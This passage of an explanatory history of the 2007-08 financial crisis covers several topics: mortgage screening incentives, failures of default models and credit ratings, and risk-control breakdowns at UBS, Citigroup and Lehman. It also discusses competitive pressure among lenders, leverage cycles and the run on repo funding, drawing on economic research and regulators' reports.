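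Cole and colleagues can't tell why the ratings rose. The officers may have looked less carefully for problems, wanted their ratings to match their decisions, or persuaded themselves that the loans were good. If they had persuaded themselves, gaming and honest error are not fully distinct here, because the incentive would have produced the error. The experiment supports the suspicion that mortgage bankers' pay helped make them optimistic about housing.

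### Why default models stopped working

Investors and rating agencies estimated defaults with statistical models fitted to earlier loans. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, explain how such a model can fail even if every number in it is accurate. They distinguish hard information, such as a credit score, which a buyer of the loan can verify, from soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that the applicant is about to lose her job.

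In a hypothetical group of applicants with the same credit score, half have secure jobs and a 4% chance of default, and half have shaky jobs and a 20% chance. A lender that will keep the loans interviews everyone and lends only to the first half, so its records show a 4% default rate for that score. A lender that will sell the loans has no reason to pay for interviews, because the buyer sees only the score and pays the same price for either borrower's loan. It lends to everyone, and 12% default, but a model fitted to the old records still predicts 4%.

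Rajan and colleagues looked for this pattern in subprime mortgages that lenders made from 1997 to 2006 and then securitised. In 1997, credit scores and the size of the loan relative to the home's value explained 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using anything else.

The researchers then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. It predicted too few, and the error grew as securitisation increased. The error was largest for borrowers with low credit scores, large loans relative to the value of the home, or little documentation, for whom an interview would have been most useful. The model already predicted too few defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, when house prices were still rising. About half of the error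 remained after the researchers updated the model over time and allowed for later changes in house prices.

The lenders in this account don't have to lie. They deliver loans with the promised scores but stop doing work that nobody pays them for. A later version of *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* puts more weight on deliberate choice, arguing that lenders had an incentive to pick loans that looked good on the traits they reported to investors. In either case, investors wrongly assumed that a score still meant what it had when lenders did more checking. If they had foreseen the change, they would have paid less for the loans.

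Default models can also fail without any such change in lenders' incentives. *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) tested models on mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including many that lenders had kept rather than sold. The models could be very inaccurate on loans from years they had not been fitted to, even after 2008, when banks had almost stopped securitising mortgages without government backing. Machine-learning methods had the same problem.

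Kiefer and Mayock argue that forecasts fail because borrowers' traits on the day of the loan have no stable relationship with what happens to them afterwards. A loan for 95% of a home's value is fairly safe if prices then rise by 10%, but dangerous if they fall by 10%. So a failed forecast isn't, by itself, evidence that anyone gamed the model. This is still compatible with the account of Rajan and colleagues, which explains why the errors of the boom were largest where soft information mattered most.

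### The dispute over a credit score of 620

The economists Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2010) tried to isolate the effect of securitisation in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had told lenders in the 1990s to be cautious about borrowers with credit scores below 620, and investors came to treat that score as a cutoff. A borrower with a score of 621 was about as risky as one with 619, but the first borrower's loan was easier to sell.

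Among subprime loans with little documentation, Keys and colleagues found about twice as many securitised loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans.

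Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014) offered a different explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Checking an applicant costs money, and is more likely to be worth it if the applicant is risky. A lender might therefore follow a simple rule of checking applicants more closely if they score below 620, even for loans it plans to keep. Bubb and Kaufman found groups of loans in which both lending and defaults jumped at 620, although lenders were no more likely to sell the loans above that score. In those groups, ease of sale could hardly have caused the jumps.

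Keys, Seru and Vig responded in 2012 with data on loans that banks had kept as well as those they had sold. They argued that securitisation did weaken checking in the market for low-documentation subprime loans, where their original result came from. The dispute affects how much blame securitisation deserves. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, lenders were following a sensible rule that saved them money, and the jump in defaults is not evidence of misconduct.

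Both sides agree that lenders looked less closely at borrowers above the cutoff, so a borrower with a score of 621 could be a worse risk than one with 619. Anyone who used the score to measure risk would have ranked those two borrowers in the wrong order. A proxy can therefore mislead people because others rely on it, even if nobody tries to manipulate it.

### How a rating depends on correlation

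To rate a CDO, an agency needed to estimate how likely its assets were to fail together as well as how likely each was to fail. Suppose that a pool contains two loans, each with a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche suffers a loss if either loan defaults, and the senior tranche suffers one only if both do. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults, from 0 for independent loans to 1 for loans that always default together, then:

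chance that both default = 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation | Junior tranche suffers a loss | Senior tranche suffers a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 16.3% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The average number of defaults is the same in every row. An analyst could estimate the risk of each loan exactly and still understate the risk of the senior tranche by a factor of ten.

Correlation between loan defaults is hard to estimate from data collected during a boom. Suppose that two loans each default 5% of the time in normal years and 55% of the time in a housing crash, and that the chance of a crash is 10%. Each loan's overall default rate is then 10%. If defaults are otherwise independent, both loans default 0.25% of the time in normal years and 3.25% of the time overall. An analyst with data only from normal years would find no correlation, and would put the risk of the senior tranche,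 which loses money only if both loans default, at a thirteenth of its true level.

The error was worse for CDOs because they consisted largely of middle slices of mortgage pools. A pool of thousands of loans already averages out individual misfortunes such as illness and divorce, so its middle slices are mainly at risk from something that affects many borrowers at once, such as a national fall in house prices. That would hit the middle slices of other pools too. Sihan Shu of the hedge fund Paulson & Co. noticed that the pools tended to have a similar mix of loans from California, Florida and other states, so combining them added little diversification. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness* reports that Paulson & Co. used this insight to bet against subprime securities.

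### Errors and evasions at the rating agencies

At first, the rating agencies' mistake was at least partly honest. The Senate subcommittee's *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* found that from 2004 to 2007 the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, lacked adequate data on how the newer kinds of high-risk mortgage would perform. But it also found that competition for business affected their ratings. An agency could earn up to $750,000 for rating a CDO, and the bank that arranged the deal could go to another agency if it expected a low rating.

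By 2006, the ratings are much harder to call an honest error. The subcommittee found that both agencies knew their ratings were inaccurate and had revised their models, yet did not use the new models to re-rate existing securities. In internal emails, staff admitted that ratings would not "hold" and discussed delaying stricter standards "to preserve market share". Investigators naturally quoted the most damaging emails. The agencies were also short of staff for the work, but they were making record profits and could have hired more people.

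More than nine in ten of the mortgage securities that the agencies rated AAA in 2006 and 2007 eventually fell to junk, the grade for risky debt, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. All 75 of Long Beach's AAA securities from 2006 fell to junk. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded more than 6,300 mortgage-backed securities and 1,900 CDOs. A downgrade is a new opinion about risk and doesn't mean investors have lost money, but the downgrades seriously damaged banks such as UBS that had relied on AAA ratings.

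Maxim Group managed eight mortgage CDOs. Two defaulted on interest payments to investors, including holders of AAA-rated slices. The rating agencies cut the other six to junk, including every slice once rated AAA.

PIMCO had been one of the largest managers of CDOs but stopped taking on new ones during the boom, partly because the quality of mortgage securities was falling. Scott Simon of PIMCO told an industry conference that the agencies' methods were too lenient for new types of loan with little history. At the same conference, Maxim's chief operating officer, Armand Pastine, called it "a cop-out" to leave a profitable deal for moral reasons. Both firms earned fees from managing CDOs and could see the same ratings, so the desire for profit doesn't explain why PIMCO left and Maxim stayed. Simon distrusted the ratings and worried about PIMCO's clients and reputation, while Pastine thought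 the managers who stayed were "doing it right".

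## Why risk controls did not stop the build-up of mortgage risk

Banks also employed risk managers to check what traders and lenders were doing and stop them if it looked too dangerous. At the banks that lost the most, these checks failed for different reasons. Some risk managers didn't know how much mortgage risk their bank had taken. Some knew and objected, but executives overruled them, as happened to James Vanasek at Washington Mutual. Others knew what the bank owned but, like the traders, thought it was safe. Better reports would help risk managers who lack information, and a veto would help those whom executives overrule, but neither would help those who agree with the traders.

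### UBS wanted fast growth and little risk

By mid-2008 the Swiss bank UBS had written off about $42.8 billion, mostly on American mortgage securities. Few competitors lost nearly as much. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), a report by the bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, traces the losses to a series of decisions, many of which looked justified at the time.

UBS's board publicly announced that it wanted its investment bank to become a market leader and overtake its closest competitors. But from 2004 until August 2007, the board and top executives also wanted to take little risk. Some staff told the regulator that these aims conflicted, at least in lending to heavily indebted companies. Others thought the investment bank could build an attractive portfolio within its existing limits, and their view prevailed.

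UBS was cautious about risk. It had lost a lot of money on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, so it preferred securities it could sell easily to loans it might have to keep. Senior managers repeatedly turned down requests for higher risk limits.

Taken together, the board's instructions amounted to a single objective with a condition attached:

maximise profit, as long as measured risk stays below the limit

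A fixed-goal optimiser with this objective would look for profitable assets that add almost nothing to measured risk, because they use up so little of the limit. Super-senior CDO tranches were ideal because they paid slightly more than it cost UBS to borrow and, thanks to their AAA rating, barely affected the bank's risk measures. UBS's strict limits may even have encouraged the investment bank to buy them, by closing off other ways to grow that looked riskier. Nobody at UBS need have planned this, since it would happen at any bank where managers look for profitable trades and approve those that fit within the limits.

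### Cheap money for every desk

UBS's CDO desk arranged CDOs and sold most of their tranches, but outside investors didn't want the super-senior ones because they paid so little interest. The desk kept these as a long-term investment and bought more from other arrangers. The profit margin was so thin that the desk had to hold an enormous amount to earn much. UBS added to its holdings during the first half of 2007, and had about $50 billion of super-senior tranches by the time the crisis began.

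The margin depended on how UBS charged its desks for money. The bank's AA+ credit rating let it borrow cheaply, and it passed the money on to all of its businesses on the same terms, whatever they bought. For example, a desk that paid 5.2% for its money and bought a tranche yielding 5.3% would earn $1 million a year on a $1 billion position. If the bank charged an extra 0.3 percentage points for assets that might become hard to sell, the desk would lose $2 million a year and have no reason to keep the tranche.

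UBS charged every desk the same to help the investment bank grow. Managers thought this was safe because they trusted the risk controls to catch anything dangerous. They had a similar reason for not limiting the balance sheet, the total value of everything the bank owned. They had discussed a limit since 2005, but UBS didn't regard the size of the balance sheet as a useful measure of risk. In March 2007 a senior risk committee again decided against a hard limit for the time being, and UBS introduced one only in mid-2007.

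A cap on total assets is crude because it treats a Swiss government bond and a subprime CDO alike, but it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of risk. Unlike the more sophisticated controls, a cap could have restricted the super-senior tranches even while everyone at UBS thought they were safe.

### A partial hedge that hid the whole position

UBS measured its trading risk mainly by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio has a given probability of staying within over a set period. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at 99% should lose more than that on only about one day in a hundred. VaR does not measure how much more the portfolio could lose on that day. Banks usually estimate VaR from past price movements, which are of little use for a new kind of security that has never been through a crash.

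The UBS desk hedged many of its super-senior tranches by paying others to bear part of any loss. Some of these hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. That seemed like enough because AAA-rated debt had rarely lost that much. UBS then left hedged positions out of the figures it gave senior managers, as if the hedges covered every possible loss.

A $1 billion tranche with such a hedge would therefore have appeared in the reports as zero.

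| Fall in the tranche's value | Loss before the hedge | Hedge pays | UBS loses | Position in senior managers' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| 4% | $40 million | $20–40 million | $0–20 million | $0 |
| 20% | $200 million | $20–40 million | $160–180 million | $0 |

UBS wrote off about $21.7 billion on super-senior tranches, about 43% of the $50 billion it had held. A hedge against losses of up to 4% of that holding would have covered less than a tenth of the write-off.

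UBS had not yet hedged some of the tranches. For others, it had bought protection from specialist bond insurers, and it relied mainly on its own internal ratings to judge whether the insurers could pay. It overlooked that a fall in the value of CDOs would weaken the insurers just when UBS had reason to claim. The rating agencies had made a similar error about correlation.

Under its approval process, UBS reviewed each partial hedge individually, and only after it already owned the tranches, so any objection would probably have come too late. The regulator thought a review of the whole business might have led to a limit on its size. Such a review was being prepared in mid-2007, but the crisis came first.

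In 2008 UBS removed American mortgage positions from its daily value-at-risk (VaR) figure because, it said, VaR was "neither an adequate measure" of their risk nor a suitable way to control it, according to Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*. VaR limits can also do harm by forcing banks to sell when prices are already falling.

### What UBS's risk managers believed

UBS's top executives lacked information, but the people who approved the hedges must have known about at least some of the tranches. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the traders, valuation staff and risk controllers who dealt with these securities had all underestimated the danger.

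UBS's traders and risk controllers also overestimated how easily the bank could sell its securities. The CDO desk was convinced that it could sell its $50 billion of tranches at short notice. Another unit invested the bank's spare cash in AAA-rated securities backed by mortgages, car loans and other debts. Its traders assumed that they could sell these within a month at an acceptable price, and the risk controllers agreed. UBS lost almost $2 billion on this reserve, which was meant to be safe.

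Stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis, were the main tool UBS's top executives used to manage risk. They should have been a check on this confidence, but staff based the scenarios on past data and discarded harsher ones as unrealistic. The actual shocks were much larger than any they had tested.

UBS's research analysts published evidence that subprime mortgages were getting worse, and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" Meanwhile, the bank's CDO and mortgage teams were asking for higher risk limits, according to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. But even the analysts did not expect AAA-rated securities to be affected, so a trader who believed everything they wrote could still have kept the super-senior tranches.

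While discussing losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, a unit that UBS had set up to invest alongside wealthy clients, UBS's internal auditors mentioned that an AAA-rated CDO can lose its protection suddenly when the slices below it absorb losses. Investigators found no sign that anyone followed up this point. The risk committee did order a detailed search for similar risks in the investment bank, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

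The regulator also described constant pressure on risk controllers to make quick decisions that were good for business. Traders found the checks tedious, and controllers tended to carry them out as quickly and sparingly as possible. Someone who already thinks a security is safe will give in to such pressure more easily, so the pressure probably made the shared mistake harder to discover.

### The regulator's finding on motives

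The Swiss regulator found no evidence that UBS's managers had deliberately harmed the bank, or had knowingly taken incalculable risks solely for a bigger bonus. It also found no evidence that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it.

Its best evidence is that in the second quarter of 2007 the managers kept even more super-senior tranches and considered asking for higher limits so that they could expand further. Anyone who expected a crash within months should have started selling, if only to protect that year's bonus.

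The finding doesn't rule out bonuses as one reason for the trades, because a manager can want a bonus and also believe that the trade is safe. The regulator also relied heavily on UBS's own inquiry and admitted that supervisors had missed the danger too, so it had some reason to accept that nobody could have foreseen the crisis.

UBS judged itself more harshly than the regulator did. When it reported its annual loss for 2008, it said it had put too much emphasis on growth and too little on controlling risk, particularly in its pay systems and performance targets, according to Risk.net's *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008*. This is consistent with the regulator's account, since pay can also influence what people honestly believe.

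Mistaken beliefs therefore seem to explain most of UBS's losses, and its targets help explain why so few people tested those beliefs. The regulator concluded that UBS had broken the legal requirement to conduct its business properly, but took no action against individual managers.

### Citigroup's chief executive and the missing report

Citigroup, which held $43 billion of super-senior CDO slices, at first looks like a simple case of missing information. Stanton (2012), a former staff member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, wrote that Citigroup could not add up its exposure to a risk across the whole company. It had about 350,000 employees and nearly 2,500 subsidiaries. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, told the commission that he knew nothing about the slices in early 2007 and first heard that they were a problem that September.

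But if Prince was right that such a position would not have caught his attention, even a perfect report in January 2007 might have changed nothing. The co-head of Citigroup's investment bank, who was much closer to the business, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he spent only a small fraction of his time on these securities.

Both men were explaining themselves after a disaster, when it was safer to admit ignorance than to admit recklessness. Still, Prince gained little by saying that he would have ignored the position even if he had known about it. His remark fits what happened at UBS, where people who knew about the tranches kept them.

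AIG's chief risk officer lacked information partly because the officer did not have the authority to demand it. According to Stanton, the division that had insured mortgage securities refused to give the officer access to information. A better computer system would not have solved that problem.

### Lehman's movable limits

Lehman Brothers' executives had the risk figures and overrode the risk limits. The firm's losses came largely from commercial property and mortgages it could no longer sell, rather than from super-senior CDO tranches.

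Lehman Brothers' main risk limit was on what it called risk appetite. Its *SEC Risk Appetite, Risk Equity Review for CSE* (2005), a presentation for its regulator, defined this as the revenue the firm was "prepared to lose" in a year. In 2006 Lehman began to keep more property investments and corporate loans instead of selling them on. It continued after subprime lenders started to fail, because it had gained on its rivals in earlier downturns by expanding while they cut back.

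Lehman raised its risk appetite limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. From May to August 2007, it left a $2.3 billion investment in the apartment company Archstone out of its risk calculation, which would otherwise have shown immediately that the firm was over its limit. Lehman eventually exceeded its separate limit for commercial property by 70% and its limit for loans to heavily indebted companies by 100%. Its regular stress tests left out commercial property.

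Lehman raised the limit again after months of exceeding it, when it could have cut its risk instead. A firm may have a good reason to raise a limit, such as having more equity to absorb losses, and these figures don't mean that Lehman was bound to lose money. But a limit that executives can raise whenever they want to exceed it works only as a warning, and Lehman's executives thought they knew better. According to Stanton, the firm also moved its chief risk officer to a less important job.

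Lehman's directors could have intervened. Anton Valukas, the bankruptcy examiner, found that they received reports on the firm's risk at every board meeting, and that managers told them the increase in risk was part of a deliberate plan to grow. The managers left out some information, including how far and for how long Lehman had exceeded some of its risk limits. Valukas found no basis for holding the directors legally liable.

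Lehman's risk managers had less power than its executives, but the outcome also depended on the executives' mistaken belief that the subprime crisis would not spread to other markets. If they had been right, people might now cite Lehman as an example of bold management in a downturn. A risk manager with a veto could have protected the firm, but only if he or she didn't share that belief.

### What better-performing firms did differently

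Bank supervisors from five countries, working as the Senior Supervisors Group, interviewed senior managers at 11 of the world's largest banks and securities firms in November 2007 and compared the firms' controls. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) found that some firms had recognised the growing risk and reduced it, some had recognised it and accepted it, and some had not fully recognised it in time.

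| | Firms that did better | Firms that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | Senior managers, traders and risk managers discussed risks across the whole firm | Businesses made some decisions in isolation |
| Valuing securities | Staff analysed the underlying loans themselves and doubted the ratings | Staff often relied on ratings and kept super-senior tranches at or near full value |
| Funding | Desks paid more for activities that could use up the firm's cash or swell its balance sheet | Desks often paid too little for this |
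| Measuring risk | Managers used several measures, sometimes including positions before and after hedges | Managers depended on particular measures with outdated assumptions |

UBS's practices closely match the right-hand column. It charged every desk the same rate for funding, relied too heavily on credit ratings and showed senior managers only the exposure that remained after hedges. If it had also reported the full size of its positions, executives would at least have seen a $50 billion figure that they could ask about.

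Some of the better firms had identified the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while this was still fairly cheap. Some had asked their consumer-lending businesses about defaults and used the answers to decide how much to risk on CDOs. After the turmoil began, better firms were also more likely to sell a small part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay. This is a good way to test a belief that traders and risk managers share, because a low offer is difficult for them to dismiss.

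Making risk managers independent was not enough. None of the firms cited a lack of independence as a problem, but at those that did worse, risk managers had less contact with the people running the business. Stanton came to a similar view after studying 12 financial firms, four of which had survived the crisis in good shape. At those four, executives regularly brought traders and risk managers together before big decisions. This gave the executives options besides accepting or rejecting a deal, such as hedging it.

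Hindsight may have influenced both studies. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they asked about controls, and may have interpreted the same habit as healthy debate at one firm and indecision at another. They also called their findings interim, and published them ten days before the rescue of Bear Stearns. However, some of the differences are hard to explain by interpretation, such as whether a firm charged its desks more for risky uses of cash.

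The supervisors returned to the subject in October 2009 and found that firms had made progress but still had weaknesses in governance, incentives, computer systems and internal controls, according to the OCC (2009), an American bank regulator.

### Whether strong risk departments make banks safer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested the value of risk management on a larger sample. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. From annual reports and other filings, they recorded six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009:

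- whether it had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how his or her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks

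Ellul and Yerramilli combined these facts into a single index, a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. They included pay measures because a bank probably listens more to a risk officer whom it pays nearly as much as its chief executive.

The measure of danger was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Across the whole sample it was 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the crisis had about 11% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also made better profits and had fewer bad loans.

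Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year. That reduction is useful, but an average bank's shares would still fall by 4.1% to 4.4% on its worst days, instead of 4.7%.

The evidence on mortgage securities in particular is less clear. Banks with higher scores seemed to hold fewer of the riskier kind, those without government backing, but this link became much weaker and was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large amounts held by the largest banks.

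Strong risk management might be linked to lower tail risk because strong risk managers restrain traders. Or a cautious bank might both avoid risk and give its risk managers high status. In that case, promoting the risk officer at a reckless bank would achieve little. It is also possible that banks planning to take big risks hire strong risk managers to keep them in check. Strong controls would then often accompany high risk even when they reduced it, which would hide their benefit.

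Ellul and Yerramilli looked at what banks did after Russia's financial crisis of 1998. The banks with high tail risk in 1998 had weaker controls over the following decade, and didn't improve them any more than other banks did. If banks chose their controls to suit their risks, those that suffered most in the crisis should have strengthened their controls most. The finding suggests instead that a bank's attitude to risk is a lasting trait that affects both its controls and its losses.

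But a lasting trait can't explain the whole link. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years, and found that its tail risk tended to be lower after its index had risen. A bank might still have become more cautious for some other reason, and so strengthened its controls and cut its risks at the same time. Further tests suggested that this wasn't the full explanation either, though the researchers say cause and effect are very hard to separate here. Strong controls probably reduce risk somewhat, and cautious banks are also more likely to build them.

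Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures a risk officer's rank and pay, but not whether the officer doubted an AAA rating. Stanton quotes a 2008 review by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that the most damaging weaknesses had not been evident in "formal structures such as governance and reporting lines". By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer. Citigroup's audit and risk committee met about twice as often in 2006 as the average committee in the sample, which would probably have raised the bank's score on the index.

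## How separate banks' decisions produced a system-wide collapse

Better controls could not fully protect a bank from what other banks did. Other banks' lending standards affected which customers and staff the bank could keep, and their sales of securities lowered the value of its own holdings. A choice that was defensible for each bank could therefore contribute to a collapse that none of them intended.

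### The cost of holding back

In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, told the Financial Times that while the music was still playing, "you've got to get up and dance", as CNNMoney recounts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In* explains that Prince was talking about leveraged lending (loans to companies with a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover). People often quote the remark as if it were about subprime mortgages. Prince also said that "things will be complicated" when the music stopped, so he didn't expect the boom in leveraged loans to last for ever.

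Prince later told the commission that no single bank could credibly have withdrawn from this business. He said that Citigroup might have lost market share or key employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010). He thought it would have been impossible to tell bankers that Citigroup was sitting out "and expect to have any people left". Prince was defending his own record, but James Vanasek also recalled loan officers threatening to leave Washington Mutual.

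Cautious firms could lose investors too. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, which lends investors' cash for short periods and lets them withdraw it at any time. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Crisis and Panic*, the fund told investors that it had earned slightly less than its rivals because it was more careful and, for example, did not buy commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt. Almost immediately afterwards, it began buying commercial paper. This debt, some of it Lehman's, soon made up half of its assets. The higher returns attracted new investors, and the fund grew faster than any of its American competitors.

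Two mortgage lenders that compete for the same customers can end up with loose standards even if both would prefer strict ones. The table gives an invented example of each lender's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, while house prices are rising.

| | Lender B stays strict | Lender B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A stays strict | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 14 |
| Lender A loosens | A earns 14, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

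If B stays strict, A earns 14 by loosening and 10 by staying strict. If B loosens, A earns 5 by loosening and 3 by staying strict. A therefore does better by loosening whatever B does, and the same is true of B. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, they both loosen and earn 5 each, when they could have earned 10 each by staying strict.

These profits don't include the losses on loose loans if house prices fall. A lender that expects those losses to average $1 million a year will still loosen its standards whatever its rival does. A lender that expects them to average $5 million will stay strict either way, because loosening would earn it at most $9 million against a strict rival and nothing against a loose one. This kind of competition therefore pushes lenders to loosen only if they expect the eventual losses to be small or expect somebody else to bear them.

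A trapped lender should welcome a rule that requires every lender to be strict. Prince said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities* (2010), though a writer at Naked Capitalism wanted to see evidence. Mortgage lenders resisted such rules. When federal agencies proposed guidance telling banks to check that borrowers could afford their payments after a low introductory rate ended, the American Bankers Association complained that the guidance overstated the risk. Countrywide switched regulators to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which an internal briefing paper described as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve.

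We would expect some of this resistance from trapped lenders, because the guidance would not have covered every lender. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, recalled concern that tighter rules for banks would favour independent mortgage lenders that the Federal Reserve did not regulate. But a bank that wanted protection from its competitors' recklessness would have had no reason to argue that the loans were safer than regulators thought. The industry's objections suggest that many lenders either believed in these loans or expected to sell them before they went bad.

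Lenders could also mistake other banks' activity for evidence that investors wanted their loans. Much of the demand for CDO slices came from other CDOs and from the arranging banks themselves. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that this demand helped keep the mortgage market going long after house prices began to fall. A lender that planned to stop when demand dried up was therefore relying on demand that the banks themselves were inflating.

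### How a small fall in prices causes large sales

Banks that held securities also affected one another through prices. Many marked their assets to market, revaluing them at current prices, so a fall in prices immediately reduced their equity. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2007) shows what happens when such a bank tries to keep its leverage at 10.

| | Assets | Debt | Equity | Leverage |
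|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Its securities gain 1 in value | 101 | 90 | 11 | 9.2 |
| It borrows 9 and buys more securities | 110 | 99 | 11 | 10 |
| Its securities lose 1 in value | 109 | 99 | 10 | 10.9 |
| It sells 9 and repays debt | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |

The bank buys more securities because their price has gone up, and sells because it has gone down. If it is the only bank doing this, prices may hardly change. But if many banks sell at once, prices will fall further and the banks will all have to sell again.

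For example, if every bank sells 9 and this lowers prices by 0.5%, each bank then has to sell another 4.5. If those sales lower prices by half as much, each bank next has to sell about 2.1, and the process soon dies out. If the first sales instead lower prices by 1%, each bank has to sell another 9, then 8.1. How far a small loss spreads therefore depends on how many other investors are willing to buy.

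Banks rarely promise to keep their leverage at exactly 10, but value-at-risk (VaR) limits can have a similar effect. If a bank holds just enough equity to cover its VaR, then:

leverage = 1 ÷ VaR per dollar of assets

A bank with $4 billion of equity and a VaR of 4% of its assets can hold $100 billion of assets. If markets become more volatile and its VaR rises to 5%, it can hold only $80 billion and has to sell $20 billion, even if it hasn't lost any money. If it has also lost $1 billion of equity, it can hold only $60 billion, whereas the lost equity alone would have reduced its limit to $75 billion. Samiri (2024) likewise explains that banks under a VaR limit may cut lending by more than their loss of equity can account for.

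During a boom, the same rule encourages borrowing. Prices have been steady, so measured risk is low, and a bank can take on more debt without breaking its limit.

### What investment banks did with their leverage

Adrian and Shin looked for this pattern in the regulatory filings of the five big American investment banks from the 1990s to early 2008. Leverage generally rose in quarters when a bank's assets grew and fell when they shrank. Household leverage moved the opposite way, because most people don't borrow more every time their house gains value. The banks made most of the adjustment through repurchase agreements, or repos, which are in effect short-term loans with a security as collateral. The bank sells the security and agrees to buy it back later, often the next day, at a slightly higher price.

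The banks had cut their assets sharply in 1998 after the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, but by early 2008 they had not yet done so again. Adrian and Shin suggest that the banks couldn't, because they had promised emergency credit to separate companies that held mortgage securities off the banks' balance sheets. When investors stopped lending to those companies in the summer of 2007, the companies drew on that credit, and the banks had to lend. To compensate, the banks cut lending that they were free to refuse, including loans to one another.

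The large reductions came later. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) found that average leverage at eight of the largest American banks and securities firms fell by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation between the second and fourth quarters of 2008. The ratio of value-at-risk to equity barely changed, as we would expect if the firms were shedding assets to keep risk in line with equity. Some of the fall may have come from equity that the government put into large banks that October, which would have lowered their leverage without any asset sales.

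The five investment banks followed the rule only loosely over the whole period. When VaR per dollar of assets was 10% higher, their leverage was about 4% lower, but it would have been about 9% lower if they had followed the rule exactly. VaR limits explain part of how these banks behaved, and probably more during the crisis than before.

### Fire sales and the run by lenders

A fire sale is a hurried sale for less than the seller could get by waiting. Prices can fall a long way because the firms that know the assets best, and would normally buy them, are short of cash too. When money market funds tried to sell commercial paper in September 2008, they found few buyers. A Federal Reserve economist told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission he had heard that dealers "weren't even picking up their phones".

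Lenders can force such sales by asking for more collateral. A lender that provides $80 against a security worth $100 is applying a "haircut" of 20%, to protect itself in case the bank defaults and the security has lost value. In *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, Gorton and Metrick (2009) calculated an average haircut for repos not backed by US government bonds, which rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. Lenders stopped accepting some kinds of security altogether.

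Gorton and Metrick illustrate the effect with a $10 trillion repo market. With no haircut, banks can borrow the full value of their securities. At an average haircut of 20%, they can borrow only $8 trillion and have to find the other $2 trillion elsewhere. Banks that can't raise it have to sell securities, which lowers prices, makes lenders more nervous and leads to larger haircuts. Gorton and Metrick compare this to a run on a bank by its depositors. They found that the trouble spread to securities with no direct connection to housing, and was more closely linked to fears about the banks than to the price of subprime debt.

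Other economists doubt that repo was so central. In *Sizing Up Repo*, Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014) studied loans to banks from money market funds and securities lenders. Repo with private asset-backed securities as collateral fell by $182 billion between mid-2007 and mid-2009. Asset-backed commercial paper, the short-term debt that many of the banks' off-balance-sheet companies had issued, fell by $662 billion. Banks had guaranteed much of this paper, so its collapse hurt them too.

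The loss of repo funding was small for the market as a whole but large for a few firms, including Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had no figures for repos between dealers or between dealers and hedge funds, so the full run may have been larger. Gorton, Laarits and Metrick later found a relationship between the haircut on a security and how likely firms were to bring it to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programmes as collateral. Both sides agree that many short-term lenders left, but they disagree about which lenders did the most damage by leaving.

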